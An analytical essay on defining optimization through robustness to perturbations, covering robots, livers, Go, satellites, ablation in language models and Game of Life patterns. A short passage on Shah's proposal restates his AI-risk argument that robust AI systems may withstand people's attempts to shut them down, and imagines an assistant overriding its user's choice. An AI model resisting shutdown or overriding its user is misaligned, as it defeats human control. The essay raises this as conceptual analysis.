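The distance between two states depends on the choice of units when the variables are of different kinds. Much of the work on resilience uses the ordinary straight-line distance, as *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) does. If we record the vase's height in kilometers and the switch's position in millimeters, lifting the vase one meter has size 0.001 and flicking the switch five millimeters has size 5. Using the same unit for both removes this problem, but the height of a vase and the voltage in a memory cell have no common unit.

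Energy provides a common unit for measuring perturbations, but it makes the robot look very fragile, since changing a single bit in its memory takes only about $10^{-14}$ joules.

The number of **bits** that change depends on the encoding. In the table, the record gives the vase's height in millimeters as a binary number, so going from 0 to 1,000 changes six digits, while going from 511 to 512 changes ten. Counting the bits that differ a minute later, when the robot's working memory has gone blank, would make the flick enormous, but it would also count the system's response as part of the perturbation. If size always included the response, any change from which a system doesn't recover would be large, and every system would be robust against small changes.

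Measured by **improbability**, the flick is the larger change in the table. This measure doesn't depend on mismatched units, a count of the after-effects, or a decision about which part of the robot optimizes. For a ball in a valley under random jostling, it agrees with energy. According to *QPot* (2015), which describes software for such calculations, the deeper the valley, the less likely random disturbances are to get the ball out. Most systems can't be represented exactly by a landscape of hills and valleys. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) extends the idea to them with a *quasi-potential*, a surface whose depth still indicates how hard it is for noise to drive the system out.

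A switch also sits in a small valley, because its spring holds it in place. The typical thermal energy at room temperature, about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, is far too small to flip it. If a perturbation's size is measured by its improbability, that size is definite only once the source of disturbances is specified. Flicking the switch is a large perturbation in a locked laboratory, where nobody is there to do it, and a small one in a nursery, where a toddler will do it within an hour.

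I think Ngo is therefore right that no purely physical measure will rank strong optimizers above weak ones, but he goes too far in saying that we need to know where the optimizing happens. We could instead specify the kinds of disturbance the system is likely to face, or stop expecting a single ranking.

### The ball and the robot

Flint sees a gradient between the bare ball and the ball with a robot. This doesn't fit well with his remark that microscopic changes can break the system in more ways once the robot is there, because a gradient requires the robot to make the system better overall.

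To compare the systems fairly, we must apply the same perturbations to both. A ball has no memory in which to flip a bit, so we place a switched-off robot beside it.

| Perturbation | Ball with a switched-off robot | Ball with a working robot |
|---|---|---|
| Shove that leaves the ball inside the rim | reaches the bottom | reaches the bottom |
| Barrier across the slope | fails | reaches the bottom |
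| Ball carved into a cube | fails | reaches the bottom |
| Bit flip that disables the robot | reaches the bottom | usually reaches the bottom |
| Sign flip in the robot's goal | reaches the bottom | fails |
| Barrier and disabling bit flip together | fails | fails |

Flint overstates the damage done by a bit flip that disables the robot. If the robot stops working on an open slope, the ball still rolls down unless the robot was holding it or is lying in its way. A sign flip in the robot's goal does reverse the outcome, because the robot then carries the ball to the highest point it can reach.

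One system is at least as robust as another if it survives every perturbation that the other survives. By this standard, neither system in the table is at least as robust as the other, because only one survives the barrier and only the other survives the sign flip. The relation is a *partial order*, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. A series of robots, each coping with everything the last one did and a bit more, forms a gradient of the kind Flint describes, but the step from no robot to a robot isn't part of that gradient.

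Weighting the perturbations would produce a ranking, but the ranking would depend on the weights. A robot with eight gigabytes of memory has about 69 billion bits. If flipping one in a million of them gives it a harmful goal, about 69,000 different single-bit flips would defeat it, and the bare ball ranks as more robust when each possible perturbation counts equally. If barriers appear every week and harmful flips happen once a century, the robot ranks as more robust when perturbations are weighted by how often they occur.

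A general theory predicts reversals like this. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* argues that design or natural selection pushes systems into rare, specialized configurations, which perform well under the uncertainties they were shaped for but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unforeseen disturbances. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* describes such systems as "robust, yet fragile", and notes that small, seemingly innocuous disturbances may ruin them. In these models the trade-off comes from dividing limited resources among possible disturbances.

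For example, suppose a forester has one unit of fire protection to divide between two regions. Nine fires in ten start in the north and one in the south, and each fire does damage equal to one divided by the protection in its region. The best division is 0.75 for the north and 0.25 for the south, which gives an average damage of 1.6 per fire, compared with 2 for an even split. If the weather changes and nine fires in ten start in the south, the average rises to 3.73 under the optimized division but stays at 2 under the even split.

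*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of the network of internet servers, which handles large swings in traffic but is highly sensitive to software bugs. The robot seems to be another such case, since its builders planned for barriers and displaced balls but not for corrupted memory. The theory describes a tendency, though, and doesn't show that every capable robot must have such a weak spot. A builder with resources to spare could store the goal in several places and have the robot compare the copies.

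### Retargetability

Flint treats one kind of sensitivity as a property worth measuring. A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic perturbation can turn it into an equally robust optimizing system with a different target set. Changing a few memory registers in the vase robot gives it a new place to put the vase, and it will then move the vase there as robustly as it did to the old place. A ball in a valley generally can't be retargeted this way. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape requires altering the DNA in all of its cells at once. Flint thinks retargetability may come close to what people mean by agency, since it lets someone who finds the right change steer the system toward their own goals.

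The sign flip in the table is therefore a failure of robustness if we hold the target fixed, but it also shows that the system is retargetable if we ask whether it still has a target.

Retargetability also depends on what counts as microscopic, as the sliding puck shows. Suppose the vase robot stores a location $m$ and moves the vase, at position $p$, toward it at a speed proportional to the remaining distance:

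$$p' = g(m - p), \qquad m' = 0.$$

For the puck, $v = g(c - x)$, so its law is

$$x' = g(c - x), \qquad c' = 0.$$

The puck and the robot follow the same equations, with $c$ determining where the puck stops just as $m$ determines where the robot puts the vase. They look different because a shove to the vase changes $p$ but not $m$, while an ordinary shove to the puck changes $c$, and so its stopping place. If the puck could be disturbed only in ways that preserve $c$, it would be as robust as the robot.

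Moving the puck's stopping place takes far more energy than moving the robot's target. Shifting the stopping place of a resting 170-gram puck by half a meter, with $g = 0.5$, means giving it a speed of 0.25 meters per second, which takes about 0.005 joules. If the robot stores $m$ in millimeters as a binary number, flipping the digit worth 512 moves its target by about the same distance and takes $10^{-14}$ joules, roughly 500 billion times less. A microscopic tap on the puck has only a microscopic effect, but in the robot's memory, flipping the digit worth 512 millimeters takes no more energy than flipping the digit worth one.

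## Perturbations inside and outside the optimizing part

Flicking a robot's off switch seems to be a different kind of disturbance from moving its vase, because the switch controls the thing that does the optimizing. Flint's definition doesn't include this distinction. His system includes the robot, the vase and the room, so every perturbation changes something inside the system, whether it moves the vase or corrupts the robot's memory. Perturbations can be divided into internal and external only after treating one part of the system as the optimizer. An *internal perturbation* changes that part, and an *external perturbation* changes anything else.

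### Drawing the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, although a robot's looks obvious. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can count as part of the person or the surroundings, so breaking it can be an internal or external perturbation. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The choice can change quantities such as the program's best policy.

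Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, which fixes the system's boundary and what counts as causing its own actions, having a goal and adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. The argument gives good reason to think that someone has to choose a boundary, but not that all choices are equally good.

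Suppose the vase robot reads its destination from a card on the wall. Swapping the card is an external perturbation. If the robot keeps the destination in its memory instead, changing it is an internal perturbation, though the vase ends up in the same new place. Flint and the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah differed on this when they discussed what it means for a machine to solve a task. Flint regarded robots with different destinations in memory as different objects placed in the same environment. Shah had imagined that the task comes with its own specification, which is closer to the card example.

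A commenter on Flint's essay suggested finding the boundary with a measure from information theory. A part of a system counts as an individual to the degree that its present state predicts its next state, beyond what its surroundings already predict. The atoms of the vase robot score well, because knowing them helps us predict what the robot will do next. But the vase scores well too, since a whole vase standing on a table will probably still be whole and standing there a second later. So the measure can find parts that are separate from their surroundings, but we can't use it to determine which of them is optimizing.

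### Duality

Flint calls a system *dualistic* to the extent that we can identify an *engine*, which does the optimizing, and an *object*, which the engine works on. A highly dualistic system may be robust to changes in the object but brittle to changes in the engine. His example of a self-driving car fits this pattern, since the car still works on another street but not after changes to a few critical memory cells.

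He contrasts this with the tree, in which he finds no engine. The best candidate is the DNA, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and a microscopic change can ruin it. But the tree keeps a copy in every cell, so damage to one copy hardly affects its growth. DNA also does nothing by itself, since it needs the cell's machinery to make proteins and the whole tree to collect water and light.

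This holds for a grown tree, but every tree that grows from seed starts as a single cell. All the tree's other cells inherit a mutation in that cell, and some mutations would change the shape of every leaf. At that stage, the tree has something much like the car's critical memory cells. So a system's duality can change as it develops, and how we judge it depends on when a perturbation occurs as well as where.

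Another commenter objected to Flint's conclusion that a tree is not a goal-directed agent. The commenter argued that the lack of a distinct engine doesn't settle the question, since a tree grows its roots toward water and drops its leaves at the right season, which looks a lot like modeling its environment and making decisions.

### Brittleness as a test for an engine

If engines are brittle and objects are not, we might be able to find the optimizer in an unfamiliar system by damaging its parts one at a time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth at first liked this idea, then rejected it as a definition but kept it as a rule of thumb. His counterexample is a well-built AI that maximizes a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). Its designers would want it to keep working if a server went down or some data on a hard drive became corrupted, and ideally even if its own source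 code contained minor bugs. Such an AI would still be the engine, with the rest of the world as its object.

Flint agreed that checking for duality is a poor way to find out whether a system contains an AI. He thinks most present-day AI systems are dualistic because they run on computers that their designers keep separate from the world and mostly undisturbed by it. He thinks people should move beyond such designs because they tend to be brittle. He also distinguished two ways of making an AI robust. One is hardening, which makes it very unlikely that anything will disturb the system. The other, which he favors, is to build an AI whose core returns to a stable configuration after something disturbs it.

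Hardening affects a robustness claim differently from recovery, because it makes perturbations rarer without reducing the harm they do. If the robot's memory is in a shielded case, fewer bits flip, but a flip that does get through is as harmful as before. The case therefore strengthens the claim if we weight flips by how often they happen, but not if the claim is only that the robot can withstand any single-bit flip.

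Now suppose the robot stores its goal in three copies, compares them every hour and corrects any bit that differs in one copy from the other two. It then recovers from any single flip in its goal. Say the goal takes up 1,000 bits and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in any hour. A single unprotected copy would suffer a flip about once in 114 years. With three copies, the comparison would produce a wrong value only if the same bit flipped in two of them within the same hour, which would happen about once in 38 billion years. By the brittleness test, the goal then hardly seems to be part of the engine, even though the smallest change that alters it has grown only from one flip to two.

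The test also picks out parts that are not engines. The robot can cope with a displaced vase but not a smashed one, because no arrangement of the pieces is a vase standing in its place. So the vase is brittle to a tap with a hammer, just as a fuse in the robot's power supply is brittle to a surge. The vase looks robust in Flint's example because the perturbations he considers move it without breaking it.

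### Removing a part

The older definition of an optimizer also relies on a perturbation, because it compares the world with one in which the system is missing or behaves randomly. Removing or scrambling a part is the most extreme internal perturbation. In the notation introduced earlier, the class $D$ contains only the removal or scrambling of the part being tested, and the part counts as an optimizer if the outcome gets much worse.

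Removing a person's liver shows only that their income depends on it. Flint defines the basin here as the states that contain a healthy person, with a healthy liver, who wants to make money. Removing the liver moves the system out of that basin, but so would removing the heart, the brain or the oxygen in the room.

Removing part of the liver is a milder and more informative perturbation. Surgeons can take out more than half of a healthy liver, and the rest grows back to nearly the original size within months. The liver therefore does have a robust target, which is roughly its size relative to the body, and that target is unrelated to money.

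We can also disturb the thing supposedly being optimized and watch how the supposed optimizer responds. A commenter on Filan's original post about the bottle cap proposed that an optimizer needs some awareness of a system's state, at least two ways of affecting it, and a link between the two that tends to raise some score. The commenter noted that the liver responds to what is in the blood, not to the bank account. If a million dollars appeared in the account overnight, the owner's brain would react at once, while the liver would react only to any alcohol the owner drank to celebrate.

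Someone could still say that the liver optimizes health, because it affects the bank balance through health. That is a much better description, and another commenter reached it by asking which effects pass through which others. But the effects of removing the liver would not, on their own, show whether its target is health or the bank balance.

### A master behind the player

Filan's Go example shows removal failing in the opposite direction. He adapted it from thought experiments named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the one Filan gives, Alice decides to kill Bob and shoots him. She doesn't know that a neuroscientist has implanted a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible, because the chip never had to act.

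In the Go example, Shin Jinseo plays the role of the chip. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Filan would win 60% of the time by himself and Shin would win 99% of the time. Removing Filan then raises his side's chance of winning from 60% to 99%.

A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* defends the test by reconsidering which outcome Filan was optimizing for. The commenter argues that if Filan cared only that his side won, he should have let Shin play, and not doing so was a shortcoming in his optimization. If he wanted to win by himself, or to have fun, removing him would make that outcome impossible, and the test gives the right verdict.

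This defense works too easily, because any part becomes indispensable once the target mentions it. Removing the bottle cap makes it impossible for *that cap* to hold the water in, and removing the liver makes it impossible to earn money with that liver. The reply notes a similar problem, that almost any behavior could count as strong optimization for doing exactly that, and therefore allows only simple goals, an approach it credits to Kosoy. But "the cap holds the water in" is about as simple as "Filan wins by himself", so this restriction doesn't rule out the first while allowing the second.

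The approach also struggles with agents who are mistaken, a problem acknowledged in the reply. In its example, people have told Alice all her life that pressing a button creates nice paintings, and have given her every kind of proof, but the button actually destroys paintings. She presses it regularly because she likes paintings, so a naive test would give her the goal of destroying them. To get her goal right, we would have to consider what pressing the button does across all the worlds in which she would have seen the same proofs. The perturbations are then changes to the world beyond her room, and each needs a probability. Using one fixed set of probabilities for everyone would make agents with different expectations look foolish, but to use Alice's own we would first have to extract them from her.

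Filan thinks that other definitions handle his example well. He says Flint's definition probably implies that he is optimizing to win, though "maybe only if I'm playing a weaker opponent". Whether this is right depends on whether Shin belongs to the system.

If the system includes Shin, it is very robust. Someone can distract Filan, make him play badly or remove him, and his side will probably still win. But the system would be just as robust if Filan were asleep at the board. Flint's definition applies to the two players, their opponent and the board together, and it doesn't imply that Filan contributes anything. It avoids the absurd verdict here, as it does for the liver, by not classifying the part on its own.

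If we leave Shin out, the system is Filan, his opponent and the board, and the caveat about a weaker opponent matters. In Go, a stronger player can give a weaker one extra stones at the start, and among amateurs one stone for each rank of difference makes the game roughly even. A player five ranks above his opponent therefore remains the favorite after a perturbation worth almost five stones. Against an equal, one extra stone for the opponent is enough to make the opponent the favorite. Against someone much stronger, the game tends toward a loss from the start, so the system isn't an optimizing system for Filan's victory, however hard he thinks. His thinking may be the same in all these games. Filan is right that Flint's definition can give the verdict he wants, but only with a suitable boundary and opponent.

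### Backups inside a neural network

Neural network researchers often use removal, which they call *ablation*. They switch off a component and measure how much the output changes. Something like Shin also appears in that research.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three of its *attention heads*, components that move information from one word's position to another, help write the correct name into the output. On average, the model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the competing one. Switching off all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, about a ninth, because eight other heads compensate. Switching off the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum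 of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network can't always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Likewise, in the Go story, taking either Shin or a spectator out of the room changes nothing while Filan is playing, and the difference between them shows only after Filan has gone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the three primary heads working and with them switched off, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they switched off other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads they remove and not just on how badly they disturb the network.

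The same idea corrects the verdict on Filan. If Shin leaves first, removing Filan lowers his side's chance of winning from 60% to zero. But the experimenter has to know who the backup is or try removing people in combination. The correction also doesn't help with the liver, which has no backup and still isn't optimizing for income.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that components like these are dormant. They argue that removal is too crude to show what happens, so they change the component by degrees instead. They run four language models on pairs of statements that differ in only one detail, which makes one true and the other false, and record the value that an important component takes on each. They then set the component to a chosen *dose* $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ it keeps its normal value, at $\lambda = 0$ it sits halfway between the two values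 and carries no information about truth, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes the value that belongs to the opposite statement. Common forms of ablation, such as setting the component to zero or to its average, produce a dose that varies from one statement to the next. Removal is therefore not a single well-defined perturbation, and full inversion, at $\lambda = -1$, is more extreme.

If the compensating components were on standby, they would do nothing until the signal fell below some level and then switch on. Ahmad and colleagues found instead that their contributions change in a straight line:

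$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $E$ is a component's contribution to the correct answer, "own" is the part of that contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Those 52 components are *counterweights*, which push against the important component's signal even without any perturbation. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

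When a counterweight offsets some of a component's effect, removing the component understates its importance, even though no other part takes over its work. Suppose a component adds 5 to an output and a counterweight always cancels 40% of whatever the component adds, so the output is 3. Deleting the component lowers the output by 3 rather than 5 because the counterweight's effect of −2 also disappears, which can look like compensation by another part.

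In the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads that this method could reach follow the straight line, and all seven are counterweights. Gong and colleagues' comparison uses only two conditions, present and removed, and a standby and a counterweight can both become more important from the first to the second. The graded experiment can distinguish a standby from a counterweight, so it is better evidence of how these heads behave. However, it covers only doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond full inversion. Shin is still a standby, because he does nothing until Filan's play becomes terrible.

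### The satellite's two targets

Flint's satellite has no engine, but most real satellites carry small rockets called thrusters that correct their orbits. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under Flint's essay, pointed out that the thrusters can be either part of the optimizing system or a perturbation of it. Which one they are depends on the target. In low orbit, thin air slows a satellite and makes it sink, so without thrusters it eventually falls to Earth.

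| | Target: this orbit | Target: wreck on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Thrusters** | part of the system, restoring lost height | perturbation, delaying the fall |
| **Drag** | perturbation, pulling the satellite down | part of the system, bringing the satellite down |

The satellite's motion is the same in both columns. The researcher found this flexibility curious and asked how we should choose what belongs to the system and what disturbs it.

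Suppose a satellite 400 kilometers up loses 2 kilometers of height a month. Restoring this height takes a change in speed of about 1.1 meters per second. If the satellite carries enough fuel to change its speed by 100 meters per second in total, the thrusters can hold the orbit for a little over seven years, and then drag brings the satellite down. If the target is staying in orbit, the system withstands drag only until the fuel runs out, while if the target is falling to Earth, the system withstands the thrusters given enough time. Both descriptions are correct, and they are consistent as long as we say how much time the system has.

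Flint's method is to put everything in the system, including the air and the thrusters. Drag and thrust then can't swap roles, because neither is a perturbation. If someone pushes the satellite off course, the thrusters correct it while they have fuel, and after that the system heads for the ground whatever anyone does to it, within reason. But overcoming drag no longer counts toward the satellite's robustness, so a satellite in airless space that never needs its thrusters would count as equally robust.

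The researcher applied the same reasoning to the billiard table. Without friction, and with perfectly elastic collisions, the balls would keep moving until nearly all of them had dropped into pockets, so she suggested treating "all balls in pockets" as the target and friction as a perturbation. This works less well than the satellite example because friction usually stops the balls on the table. She argued that Flint requires only a tendency toward the target, not arrival. But he also requires the tendency to survive the perturbations, and balls at rest have no tendency to move. If a system could qualify for any target that it would reach without its obstacles, a book on a shelf would be an optimizing system whose target is lying on the floor.

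### Disturbing the people instead of the program

In his comment on Flint's essay, Shah approached the problem of parts by adding an object instead of removing one. He said that an object solves a task if putting it into an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for the task's target. He defined an "optimizing AI" as a program that solves at least one interesting task in this sense.

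The liver qualifies again here. If the environment is a person without a liver, together with the rest of the economy, adding a liver produces an optimizing system for that person's bank balance. Flint's answer to Shah partly fixes this. He thought the object should solve its task in a reasonably broad range of environments, and a liver works only in a compatible body.

Shah noticed a similar problem with software. An accounting program and its user form an optimizing system for correct accounts, and a video game and its player form one for winning the game. Neither is the kind of AI he had in mind. He suggested that it might help to require the whole system to be robust to perturbations in any human behavior in the environment.

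In the accounting case, a bookkeeper types 540 instead of 450 on one side of an entry. The program flags the entry because the two sides differ by 90, and the bookkeeper corrects it, so the bookkeeper and program together recover from the error. But if the bookkeeper ignores the warning, enters the same wrong figure on both sides, or stops entering receipts, the accounts stay wrong. The program can't find the missing receipts itself, so it fails Shah's requirement.

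Shah's restriction disturbs everything except the suspected optimizer and checks whether the outcome survives, whereas removal takes the optimizer away and checks whether the outcome suffers. Shah proposed the restriction only for programs, but it also gives good verdicts on the harder cases. If the liver's owner stops going to work, the income stops and the liver does nothing about it, so the liver does not count as optimizing for income. If Shin leaves the room, Filan still beats a weaker opponent, and if Filan leaves, Shin wins, so both players count as optimizing for the win.

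The restriction doesn't exclude trivial systems. A ball rolls into its valley whatever the people nearby do, as long as they don't touch it, so Shah still needs his condition that the task be interesting. "Any human behavior" is also too broad, since it includes smashing the computer with a hammer, which would stop any current program.

Even a narrower version of the restriction can exclude AI systems because they follow instructions. Suppose an assistant books whatever journey its user asks for. If the user asks for Rome instead of Paris, the assistant books Rome, so the whole system isn't robust for the target "a ticket to Paris". It is robust only for a target such as "the journey the user wants", which changes with the user's behavior. An assistant that kept booking Paris anyway would pass the restriction for a fixed target. Shah's argument for AI risk is that, as AI systems become more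 general and robust, the perturbations they withstand may come to include people's attempts to turn them off. A program that stops when its user tells it to would fail his restriction unless we left such instructions out of the perturbation class.

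## Perturbations made exact in Conway's Game of Life

In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970, we can list every disturbance that a pattern might meet and say exactly where the pattern ends and its surroundings begin. Nobody can do either for a robot or a liver. Life runs on an endless square grid in which each cell is alive or dead and all the cells update together, one step at a time. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

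Some arrangements of live cells last under these rules. A *block*, a two-by-two square, never changes. A *glider*, a group of five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An *eater* is a seven-cell pattern that doesn't change by itself, and if a glider runs into it in the right way, the glider disappears and the eater regains its shape.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), by the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, uses this universe to define Flint's notion of robustness exactly.

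### A set of contexts

A *pattern* is a state of the whole grid. Krakovna and Kumar represent both an agent and its surroundings as patterns, since both consist of the same cells. The agent $p$ has finitely many live cells, and its surroundings $c$ are called the *context*. A *mask* $m$ marks the cells that belong to the agent, and *instantiation* puts the agent into the context:

$$c_m(p)(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if } m \text{ marks cell } (i,j),\\ c(i,j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

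By default the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches them, so the agent starts with a border of dead cells around it. A *property* $P$ is a set of patterns, which plays the role of Flint's target set, and a run *achieves* $P$ if the board is in $P$ at some step. The definition of robustness is then:

> A pattern $p$ is robust for $P$ within $C$ if, for every context $c$ in $C$, the run that starts from $c(p)$ achieves $P$.

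The set $C$ is the perturbation class. The *basin of attraction* is the largest set of contexts within which $p$ is robust for $P$, so $p$ is robust within $C$ exactly when $C$ lies inside the basin. This is close to Kosoy's account of robustness, and here it follows from the definitions, though someone still has to choose $C$.

We can also fix $C$ and look for the *minimal property*, the smallest $P$ for which $p$ is robust. For an eater and a suitable set of incoming gliders, the minimal property contains only the board with the eater alone, because every starting board ends there, however far away the gliders start. For a block whose contexts contain other unchanging patterns (*still lifes*) that don't overlap or interact with it, each board stays as it was, so the minimal property contains as many boards as there are contexts.

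Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of $P$ and $C$. They consider counting the patterns in a set, measuring the patterns themselves, and using the length of the shortest description. If each context may also include one distant block anywhere on the grid, the eater has infinitely many contexts and equally many final boards, so counting can't show that the set of final boards is smaller.

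A run can achieve its target and then leave it. If the target is "there is a block here", every run that starts with a block there achieves it at step zero, even if a glider wrecks the block 50 steps later. Krakovna and Kumar mention a stronger condition, under which a run *fixes* $P$ if the board stays in $P$ from some step onward. The two conditions agree when a board that enters $P$ can never leave it. They differ for things that keep something in place, such as a bottle cap, where only the stronger condition is a real test because the weaker one is already met at the start.

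### A glider on its way

Under this definition, any perturbation must be part of the starting board. For example, we can disturb an eater at about step 400 by starting with a glider about 100 cells away diagonally, heading for the eater. Krakovna and Kumar call this an *embedded perturbation*. They acknowledge that a definition based on interrupting the run and changing some cells might also be illuminating.

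An embedded perturbation obeys the same rules as the agent. It has a source and a path, and it sometimes leaves debris. This makes it easy to represent a disturbance that lasts. A *glider gun*, for example, fires gliders at regular intervals forever, and an eater in the right place can absorb the whole stream. But the gun remains on the board, so the run counts as a success only if the target allows for the gun.

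A student essay by Larson distinguishes between two kinds of error in Life, the computer sometimes applying the rules wrongly and gliders arriving from a distance. Larson suspects that gliders are easier to withstand, because a barricade of cells around the pattern could stop them. Applying the rules wrongly to one cell has the same effect as an intervention that *toggles* it in mid-run, from dead to alive or the reverse. A barricade doesn't help against that, because the error can occur behind it.

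A commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post thought that external and embedded perturbations weren't fundamentally different, since we can always enlarge the system to include the experimenter. The reply was that some external perturbations probably have no embedded equivalent. This is certain in the Game of Life, which has patterns called *Gardens of Eden* that no earlier state of the board can lead to. An experimenter can draw one on the board at step 400, but no starting context could have produced it by then. Enlarging the system to include the experimenter would mean adding something that isn't made of Life cells, and the result would no longer be the Game of Life.

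The mask also limits how a context can start. Instantiation always copies in the whole agent, so none of the agent's cells can be missing, and with the default border no live cell can touch the agent. The same commenter asked whether the mask follows a glider as it moves, and was told that after instantiation there is just an ordinary board. The definition therefore needs a boundary between agent and surroundings only at step zero, which is much less than an ablation experiment needs.

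Contexts can also change what a pattern does without damaging it. Life enthusiasts have built Turing machines, which are general-purpose computers, out of Life cells. Krakovna and Kumar treat such a machine as retargetable, because changing its input tape makes it compute the answer for a different input. It is therefore not robust within any set of contexts that includes one where something rewrites the tape. They suggest that retargetability and robustness may conflict in general, because if a small change can redirect a pattern, so can a context that makes that change.

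### The block, cell by cell

Krakovna and Kumar match Flint's test cases with patterns in Life. The bottle cap corresponds to the block, which stays in place but is easy to destroy and brings about nothing more specific than its own existence. They don't count the block as an optimizing system. We can check by hand that it is easy to destroy.

Each of the block's four cells touches the other three. If we delete one, the remaining three have two live neighbors each and survive. The empty corner has three live neighbors, so it comes alive, and the block is whole again after one step.

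Adding one live cell against the side of an intact block empties the board in four steps. The two block cells on that side now have four live neighbors each, so they die. The other two block cells survive, as does the added cell, which has two live neighbors. Two dead cells that now have three live neighbors come alive. This leaves five live cells after the first step, three after the second and two after the third.

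By symmetry, there are only a few kinds of cell to toggle:

| Toggled cell | Number of such cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own | 4 | block restored after one step |
| Touching a side | 8 | empty board after four steps |
| Touching only a corner | 4 | a different still life with five cells, the *boat* |
| One cell away, in line with the block's rows or columns | 8 | a different still life with six cells, the *beehive* |
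| One cell away, just out of line | 8 | empty board after five steps |
| Diagonally one cell away from a corner, or anywhere farther off | 4, plus the rest of the grid | added cell dies, block unaffected |

The block recovers from toggles at only 8 of the 36 cells listed here in and around it. Whether the block, the bottle cap's counterpart, counts as robust depends on which rows we include. If the class contains only deletions of a single cell, the block recovers from every perturbation. With the default mask, the first three rows drop out because none of them is a possible context. The block still isn't robust, since filling any of 16 of the 20 nearest cells that a context can fill destroys it.

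The class could also contain every toggle on a 100-by-100 board with the block in the middle. The block then survives 9,972 of the 10,000 toggles, which isn't enough to meet a definition that includes the phrase "for every context".

### Which gliders an eater survives

The ball in a valley corresponds to the eater, which Krakovna and Kumar count as an optimizing system because different starting boards end with the eater alone. The ball with a robot corresponds to a hypothetical eater that moves around and consumes other patterns.

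The post originally described the eater as robust in any context that contains only *spaceships* (moving patterns, of which the glider is the simplest) traveling toward it. A commenter named Alex pointed out that the eater survives gliders but not all spaceships, and only when the gliders travel along one specific diagonal relative to the eater. Alex thought that the glider might also have to be at the right point in its four-step cycle, but this isn't necessary for a single glider. A glider goes through all four of its shapes as it travels, and the eater doesn't change while it waits, so a glider on the right path that starts in a different shape just reaches the eater a few steps earlier or later.

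The authors replaced "spaceships" with "gliders", but the claim is still too strong if read literally, because they still write only that the gliders travel in the direction of the eater and don't mention the diagonal. Alex also objected to their description of the basin as exactly these contexts, since many patterns die out by themselves before they reach the eater. The authors now say that the basin includes the incoming gliders and more.

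Other designs tolerate more gliders. In a comment on the same post, Oscar Cunningham mentions Eater 2, which can absorb gliders on four neighboring diagonals. Another pattern, the Highway Robber, catches gliders that pass right at its edge, so several of them in a staggered row form a wall. The wall fails if two gliders arrive too close together on the same path, just as the cubic law failed when kicks of a harmless size came too quickly. A description of the tolerated perturbations must therefore specify the gliders' direction, their possible paths and the minimum gap between gliders on the same path.

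The target also restricts the class of perturbations. A glider that misses the eater does not harm it, but the glider keeps flying, so the eater is never alone on the board. A block a thousand cells away has the same effect. For the eater to be robust with "eater alone" as the target, we have to exclude every perturbation that leaves something else on the board, even if it never touches the eater.

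### The empty board

The original table of analogies also listed the empty board as Life's counterpart to death and classed it as an optimizing system. A lone live cell or an isolated pair dies at the next step, so an empty board with a few such cells scattered over it soon becomes empty again.

One commenter doubted this because death is a large target, and there are a great many ways to be dead. The reply was that in Life the target is a single board, on which "even the noise is gone", while the basin contains every board that has no group of more than three live cells. (That limit is slightly too generous. Three live cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever, and three in an L shape become a block.)

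Another commenter overturned the verdict by asking whether the bottle cap's counterpart was also robust to added cells, which would make it an optimizing system too. It is robust to them if they are far enough away. If one live cell is added to a finite pattern, at least three cells away from all of the pattern's live cells, then no dead cell touches both the pattern and the added cell. The added cell therefore can't cause any births, and it dies at the next step. From then on, the board is the same as if the cell had never been added. There are infinitely many places to add such a cell, and all of them lead to the same board.

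If the empty board counts as an optimizing system because it absorbs such cells, so does every finite pattern, including the block and the glider. Krakovna and Kumar withdrew the verdict and added a note saying that this result is "not very interesting". This is the dummy-variable problem from the comments on Flint's essay, except that nobody had to add the dummy variables, because Life's rules already reset distant cells to zero.

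The first commenter wouldn't have withdrawn it. If two planets 20 light-years from Earth are going to collide in less than 20 years, nothing people do here can affect the collision, so the universe as a whole robustly reaches the state in which they have collided. On this view, the universe contains two independent optimizing systems, and we should analyze them separately. Likewise, a board with an eater in one place and a dying cell in another contains two independent systems until an influence from one can reach the other, which is easy to check in Life because influence spreads by at most one cell per step.

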